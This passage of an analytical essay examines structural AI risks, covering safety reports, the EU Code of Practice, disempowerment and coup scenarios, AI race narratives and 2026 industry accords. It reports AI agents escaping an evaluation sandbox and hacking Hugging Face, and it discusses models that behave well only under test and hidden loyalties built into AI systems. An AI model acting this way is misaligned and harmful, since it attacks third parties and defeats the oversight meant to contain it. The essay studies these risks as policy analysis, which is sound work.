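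In the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the part on systemic risks had six sections, covering jobs, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration and the danger of relying on a few systems, the environment, privacy, and copyright. The February 2026 edition has two, on jobs and human autonomy. The autonomy section is new and, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, includes how using AI may change the way people practise and keep their skills.

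The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which would explain much of its narrower scope. Topics that lost their own sections may still be covered elsewhere in the report. Computer Weekly, for example, says the new edition still covers AI's effect on the environment. But market concentration was the most clearly structural subject of the six, and someone reading only the headings would learn less about who controls AI from the new edition than from the old one.

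The section on jobs improves on the 2019 essay, which didn't say who would lose when companies replaced workers. Inside Privacy reports that demand seems to have fallen for work that AI can easily do, such as writing and translation, and risen for skills such as programming machine-learning systems. Total employment has not changed significantly, but people starting out in occupations exposed to AI may be worse off.

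### The causes of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

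On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings on the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI identified different kinds of causes.

| Kind of cause | What OpenAI identified | What it plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The models acted against the goals of their tasks, and the controls meant to isolate them failed | Strengthen the security of its research systems and do more to align models in training |
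| Organisational | Early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and guardrails already in use in its products would have detected the attack | Monitor the models' reasoning more widely and centralise its response to incidents |
| Competitive | No cause of this kind appears among the headings of its plan | No measure of this kind appears among them either |

OpenAI was frank about the first two. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the admission about early signals, which fits Barkett's point about warnings that don't reach the people who could act on them. The point about guardrails, a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), also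 describes a choice, because OpenAI had suitable protection for customers' use of its models but apparently did not rely on it for its own research.

A structural analyst would want to know why the guardrails were not in place. Perhaps they would have spoiled the evaluation, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards. Perhaps they were expensive, nobody thought of them, or a release date was close. Only a close release date would point to competition. The outside reviewers were poorly placed to find the reason, because OpenAI (2026) had described their task as an assessment of "model behavior", which would mostly lead them to causes in the models. The NTSB, by contrast, examined Uber's staffing, its safety plans and the state that let it test.

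Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. A pressure shared by the three rivals could explain their similar mistakes, but so could their shared methods of training and testing. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, says that OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and governance structures the whole industry should adopt.

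The EU Code might not have produced a fuller account. After a serious incident, signatories must report the chain of events and analyse the root cause. As the Code describes it, that analysis covers the model's outputs, what contributed to them and which safeguards failed, so a company could complete it without mentioning a deadline.

The attack is also evidence for the Code's selection of risks. It involved cyber offence and a loss of control, two of the four risks that the Code requires companies to assess and that critics had thought too theoretical. Hugging Face, which suffered the attack, had objected a year earlier to the list of selected risks in the third draft, and had wanted companies to be able to concentrate on more immediate concerns.

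### Should a duty be measurable?

The best defence of short lists is that a company can only obey a duty if it knows what would satisfy it. Oliver and colleagues wanted specific measures for this reason, and because vague ones are easy to evade. If the law told a developer to keep its effect on democracy acceptable, the developer could write a reassuring chapter each year and change nothing, and a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. A duty must also concern something the developer controls, and a company that sells a model to banks may never see the loan applications that the banks reject.

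This is a good argument, but it doesn't explain the lists. Discrimination is one of the easier harms to test for. A developer can give its model 1,000 pairs of job applications, identical except for a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and count how often it prefers the man's. Loss of control is much harder to measure, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Samwald and colleagues warn evaluators about this problem, yet assessing loss of control is compulsory and assessing discrimination is not. The drafters presumably gave more weight to how severe a harm could be and whether only advanced models could cause it. Those may be the right priorities, but they are value judgements, and the word "measurable" makes them sound like a technical constraint.

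Market power can also be measured. Competition authorities often use an index that is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. If four companies hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The index doesn't describe the companies' models, so it would stay the same even if the biggest company made its model perfectly safe.

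The lists leave out most structural risks because they are built around measuring individual models. Constructivists would add that this choice affects which dangers are taken seriously. Once companies employ people to test models and regulators employ people to read the results, the dangers that show up in tests get funding and staff, and it is easy to treat the rest as matters of opinion. Jasanoff made much the same point about risk analysis in general.

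The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offered a partial solution by allowing that a company might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to reduce it. A developer can't fix a concentrated market alone, but it knows how many businesses depend on its model, what they would do if the model failed, and which of them could switch to a competitor. A code could require the developer to report those facts without making it responsible for the whole market. The final Code leaves some room for this, since companies may judge risks outside the compulsory four by criteria other than measurable capability levels. However, a company would first have to decide that its own market power is a systemic risk.

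## 2025 and 2026: Whether power and competition are treated as choices

By 2025, several safety researchers had made power their main subject. Their work is the fairest test of the fixed-structure and authority objections. Earlier versions of the structural view had not fully answered either one.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, including David Krueger, posted *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. In most catastrophe scenarios, an AI suddenly escapes human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* instead starts by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But Kulveit and his co-authors think it matters more that the systems can't run without people. This is easy to overlook because every economy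 so far has needed workers.

| System | Why it needs people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers make goods and spend their wages on them | Companies need fewer workers, who have less to spend, so production follows other buyers |
| State | Citizens pay taxes, mostly obey without force, and staff the army and police | Tax comes mainly from AI profits, and machines do the watching and fighting |
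| Culture | Ideas spread through people, and an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out with them | AI systems produce, select and pass on ideas, sometimes only to one another |

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of its output has gone to pay for labour. People can buy coffee because they earn wages, and they earn wages because somebody needs their work.

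The argument about the state is similar. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on workers and $20 billion from taxes on the profits of AI companies. A strike by half the workforce could cost it $40 billion. If the shares change to $10 billion and $90 billion, the same strike would cost only $5 billion. The budget is the same size and everyone can still vote, but the government has much less reason to listen to workers. Kulveit and his co-authors compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without bargaining with taxpayers. AI could free a government further than oil does, because even an oil-rich dictator needs human police, who can refuse orders.

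"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that using one system to correct another can shift the burden rather than remove it. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. Similarly, a government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read, and a government that answers more directly to voters is more exposed to whatever shapes their opinions. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying for rules that increase those profits.

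Rising pay may also mislead people at first. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. Workers therefore have little reason to object during the years when a strike would still hurt employers. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their say in what happens. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

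Political influence probably depends less on being useful than Kulveit and his co-authors argue. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and receive large sums from the state, yet politicians are afraid to upset them. Norway's government has stayed responsive despite enormous oil revenues, although the country was already a democracy when it found oil. Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that both cases rely on institutions that formed when governments needed most of their citizens. Nobody knows how long such institutions would last once that need had gone.

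Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published a version of the argument, as *Position*, in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference. The search for the review of 81 papers about catastrophe ended in September 2024, too early to include this one. At least some work on institutions now appears in the peer-reviewed literature where critics look for it.

### A process with few people in it

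*Gradual Disempowerment* names culprits most readily when discussing the past. Its clearest case is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. For the present, it mentions groups with interests: AI companies that resist regulation to protect future profits, states that compete for economic and military advantage, and people who want to reduce the stigma of having an AI partner. The passages about the future identify hardly anyone. "Decision-makers at all levels" come under pressure to replace people, and rivals displace those who resist. This is the competitive mechanism Dafoe described in 2015, extended to managers, officials and artists.

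"Gradual Disempowerment" illustrates how a culture can flourish and still lose influence with the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, who now have better tools for making and sharing traditional art but are marginal within modern states. The comparison is apt, but it leaves out the decisions that caused their loss of influence. Governments took their land, broke treaties and sent their children to boarding schools. A reader who learned about disempowerment only from this example would look for an impersonal trend and not, as a historian would, for the officials who signed the orders.

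The paper's proposal to track AI's share of the economy as a category separate from labour and capital raises a similar problem. The measure would show how fast machines were replacing workers, but an AI system doesn't normally own what it earns. Its income belongs to a company and, through it, to shareholders, whom the new category would make harder to see. The paper also suggests tracking the distribution of wealth, which would help to correct this.

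"Gradual Disempowerment" cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens for the claim that people influence large social systems, which influence them in turn. Giddens also held that social structures last only as long as people keep acting in ways that reproduce them. This second claim could have kept people in the paper's account, because taking it seriously means asking, at each step towards disempowerment, who had to keep doing what.

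The remedies are real choices, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and limits on AI systems' owning assets. But Kulveit and his co-authors say more about why each would fail than about who could adopt it and who would oppose it. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more profit it sacrifices, and a country that holds back on AI will fall behind. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They may be right, but their view assumes that AI progress will continue without interruption, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds in several of them. Progress continues only while investors pay for it and governments permit it, so the assumption includes a long series of decisions by both.

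The paper does better on authority than any version of the structural idea up to 2024, because the harm it describes is the public's loss of power. It calls for faster and more representative democratic processes, and for AI delegates that could argue for people's interests. It argues that direct democracy alone probably wouldn't help, since that could make a state easier to manipulate. However, its baseline is that today's systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, though not necessarily just. A warehouse worker who can't refuse the software that times her has less influence to lose than the argument supposes, so her first concern may be gaining influence rather than keeping it.

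### When somebody seizes power on purpose

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the same dependence on people but focuses on those who plot to seize power. Plotters have always needed helpers, and helpers can refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because members of an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament. If machines do the work of soldiers and officials, that protection disappears.

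Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its products, for instance in military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into networks until the group was strong enough to take over.

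Each of these stories includes a person who makes a decision and someone else who could have prevented it. The remedies are also assigned to specific actors. Developers should write and enforce rules against such uses, have their systems checked for hidden loyalties, and share their best models with several parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

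A coup is barely structural by the rough test in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, because one person's ambition makes most of the difference. But institutions determine whether that ambition is enough. The work therefore supports Clarke and Whittlestone's view that structure is more useful as a perspective than as a category. It also suggests that analysts can name people and still study incentives, which would meet most of the fixed-structure objection.

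The report by Davidson and his co-authors is also narrower than a critic would like, because it is concerned with illegitimate seizures of power. A company could become indispensable by selling good products, hiring former officials and paying for election campaigns, without ever doing anything resembling a coup. Chen similarly warned that a promise of protection from lawless violence can make lawful violence look acceptable. The report's proposals would protect the public mostly by dividing power among companies, auditors and officials. This is much safer than leaving power with one of them, but it does not give the public a part in deciding what AI should be for.

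### Safety plans that gather power

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that some plans for AI safety have encouraged the concentration of power. She borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between "dynamism", a world of experiment and competition, and "stasis", a world that somebody designs and controls. She finds a tendency towards stasis in several popular AI safety ideas, though she doesn't think AI safety has to favour it. Safety researchers long assumed that it was better to have few leading AI projects, perhaps only one, because a few could coordinate more easily and regulators could watch them. In 2023 many people in AI policy who worried about existential risk wanted governments to license the training of the most advanced models. Most of the plans for success that she has heard end with a single project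 building artificial general intelligence, and leave what it does next for later.

The earlier example of ten firms shows why the idea appeals to anyone who thinks about structure. With only two such firms, the chance of disaster falls from 89% to 36%, even if neither has become more careful. But those two firms then control the technology, so a sound structural argument for reducing competition can strengthen the authority objection.

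According to Toner, researchers increasingly include concentrated power in their lists of existential risks. She gives some of the credit to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who was sharing a draft essay along these lines with others in AI safety from mid-2024. The idea that AI could support a permanent dictatorship was older, but in her experience people started treating it as a reason to doubt centralised control only fairly recently. On this subject, then, the field broadened its view about five years later than defenders of AI safety claim, after many critics had already written.

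She favours transparency, whistleblower protection, independent audits, and openly available models, with some caution before releasing the most advanced ones. These measures let outsiders check and criticise the companies. She admits she has no full solution and insists that the dangers are real, whatever one thinks of the plans for dealing with them.

Other people in the field have admitted that AI safety advocates tend to gather power themselves. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, prefer to hire people who share their worries, and sometimes keep research secret. They also helped found three of the leading AI companies. Their motives need not be selfish, since any campaign needs some influence, and someone who believes that a catastrophe is close and that nobody else will act in time has an obvious reason to want it. But outsiders can't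 inspect motives, so they sensibly judge a plan by who would gain power from it.

This explains part of the hostility to AI safety better than the theory that critics haven't kept up with the literature. O'Sullivan's charge that developers present themselves as humanity's guardians is about power, and listing more social causes wouldn't answer it. Those who make the admission recommend work that the public can see as legitimate, such as informing people about AI and building safeguards against anyone taking control. They also warn against believing that one's own group must ensure a good outcome, because people who believe this will try to control everyone who might prevent that outcome.

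### Talk of a race as a cause of racing

The AI race is where the fixed-structure objection is easiest to test, since so many arguments for haste depend on the race. A constructivist argument about it appeared within the safety field a year before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of both an actual race and describing AI development as one. They worried that racing would lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They thought that describing AI development as a race could help bring one about, and they suggested other descriptions that would encourage cooperation. The paper shared a best-paper award sponsored by the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded.

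An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Two governments must each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 4. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. A government that sees a 20% chance of its rival racing can expect 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. If speeches and newspaper advertisements then convince it that the chance is 40%, it can expect 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. Its rival sees this and races too. Each government's fear that the other will race is now accurate, even though the technology hasn't changed.

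Talk matters here only because both governments do best when they both hold back. If racing alone scored 5, a government would do better by racing whatever it expected of its rival, and reassurance would be useless. Something would have to change the scores, such as a treaty with penalties. So constructivists and those who stress competition disagree partly about how large a prize the winner would get. But talk can also make the prize seem larger. If governments are persuaded that the first country to build very advanced AI will dominate the others for good, they will think racing is the better choice whatever their rivals do.

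Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a longer version of the argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the existing race is mainly between American companies. If so, the US government could set rules for all the most important competitors without China's consent.

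The evidence about China mostly supports him. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a spring 2026 article that draws on a forthcoming paper he co-wrote, reports that China's main plan for AI does not mention artificial general intelligence. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, and want industries to use it. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project on the American model would need. The Chinese company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

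"Exaggeration" may be a better word than "fiction". The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build general intelligence, and China promises in its latest five-year plan to explore ways of developing it. Published plans also would not reveal a secret project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more careful. It denies that the countries are in such a race yet, but accepts that some people believe they are.

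### Who told the story, and why

Transformer names the people who maintained the pressure, as the fixed-structure test requires. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told American senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full page in *The Washington Post* to tell President Trump that America had to win "the AI War". His company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. According to the article, Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a giant project to build general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up, but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

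Politicians used the story as well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and companies, such as Senator Ted Cruz, present regulation as a handicap in the contest with China. It calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice". In their review of writing on the supposed "AI cold war", He and Heeks found critics arguing that this story serves technology firms and defence contractors and creates self-reinforcing militarisation. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a similar complaint from outside the safety field, that talk of general intelligence makes the race look inevitable.

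Some of the people who told the story were close to AI safety, which is awkward for the field's defenders. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that allied democracies build AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their rivals, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they became more democratic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. CSET and RAND, two research organisations that influenced American restrictions on chip sales to China, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

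A story can be true even if it benefits the people who tell it, and the article accepts that some of them are sincere. Someone who fears what an authoritarian state would do with powerful AI may think that restricting its access to chips is the most responsible policy available. But some safety researchers helped persuade a government that it was in a race, rather than just observing one from outside. Others, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, have done more than most critics to show how that happened.

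If he is right that talk of a race creates one, then after eight years of such talk the race should be at least partly real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives a milder warning that China may not be racing now but may feel it has to if the story is widely believed. Wendt would expect this, since he thought a system of suspicion becomes a fact for everyone inside it. At that point, telling governments they were misled is not enough. They also need a way to show one another that they are holding back.

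In September 2026 the two governments took a small step in this direction by agreeing to hold talks after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement used the plainer "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The names are weak evidence, but the difference fits the finding that China's government mostly talks about AI as a technology to use, while the American government mostly talks about it as a contest to win.

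### Who sets the pace?

During 2026 AI companies began to discuss openly whether they could slow down. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

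There is a case for the change. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the world may be no safer. A promise also protects nobody if the company would break it under pressure. By stating its condition, Anthropic also told governments and rivals what would have to change before it could stop.

But if every company adopted the same rule, at most one could ever have to pause, because at most one can have a significant lead. If the two best companies were level, neither would have to pause, even if both thought their next model was too dangerous. Each would be acting reasonably given what the other was doing, but together they would leave no company in the industry required to pause when it mattered most. The policy treats competition as an outside condition, although Anthropic is one of the companies that create it.

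On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". An employees' letter in July was titled "Pacing the Frontier", so the idea did not come only from chief executives. According to ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, he proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

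On a hopeful reading, this shows people choosing to change the structure. The man who in 2024 wanted democracies to build AI as fast as they could was now asking everyone to slow down. His company moved first, without waiting for a guarantee, and its closest rival made the same promise instead of exploiting the opening. This is how Wendt thought rivals could learn to trust each other. It also counts against the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competitors will displace anyone who resists, at least for measures that require as little sacrifice as this one.

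The less hopeful reading is that letting evaluators in is a small concession compared with delaying a model, and that the step that would affect speed is one no company could take alone. Agreements between competitors about how fast to release products may also break competition law, so the companies would probably need a government's permission. Some of the same people were also still working against binding rules. Transformer reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz had launched a campaign fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. One test of O'Sullivan's complaint that companies hide behind the race is whether they support rules that would bind their rivals too. On this evidence, the industry both supports and opposes such rules.

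On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). These measures are sensible, and Barkett et al. would recognise several of them, but none limits the speed of development. Zuckerberg could therefore sign the accord and still hold the view he had implied two weeks earlier, that the industry didn't need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

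NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, notes that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". The evidence so far therefore favours the view that the companies are setting the terms. They have shown that pace is a choice, as constructivists claim and several of the companies used to deny, but they have not given anyone else a share in that choice. Nobody signed on behalf of the workers, users or bystanders the technology affects, and no legislature voted on the accord.

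The accord also leaves open who would watch the president. Davidson and his co-authors worried most about heads of government and the leaders of AI projects, and wanted each to check the other. The accord is an agreement between these same people, and Trump said he would choose its overseer. This doesn't suggest that any of them is planning anything improper, but an overseer appointed by the president can restrain the companies only as far as he wishes, and can do little to restrain him.
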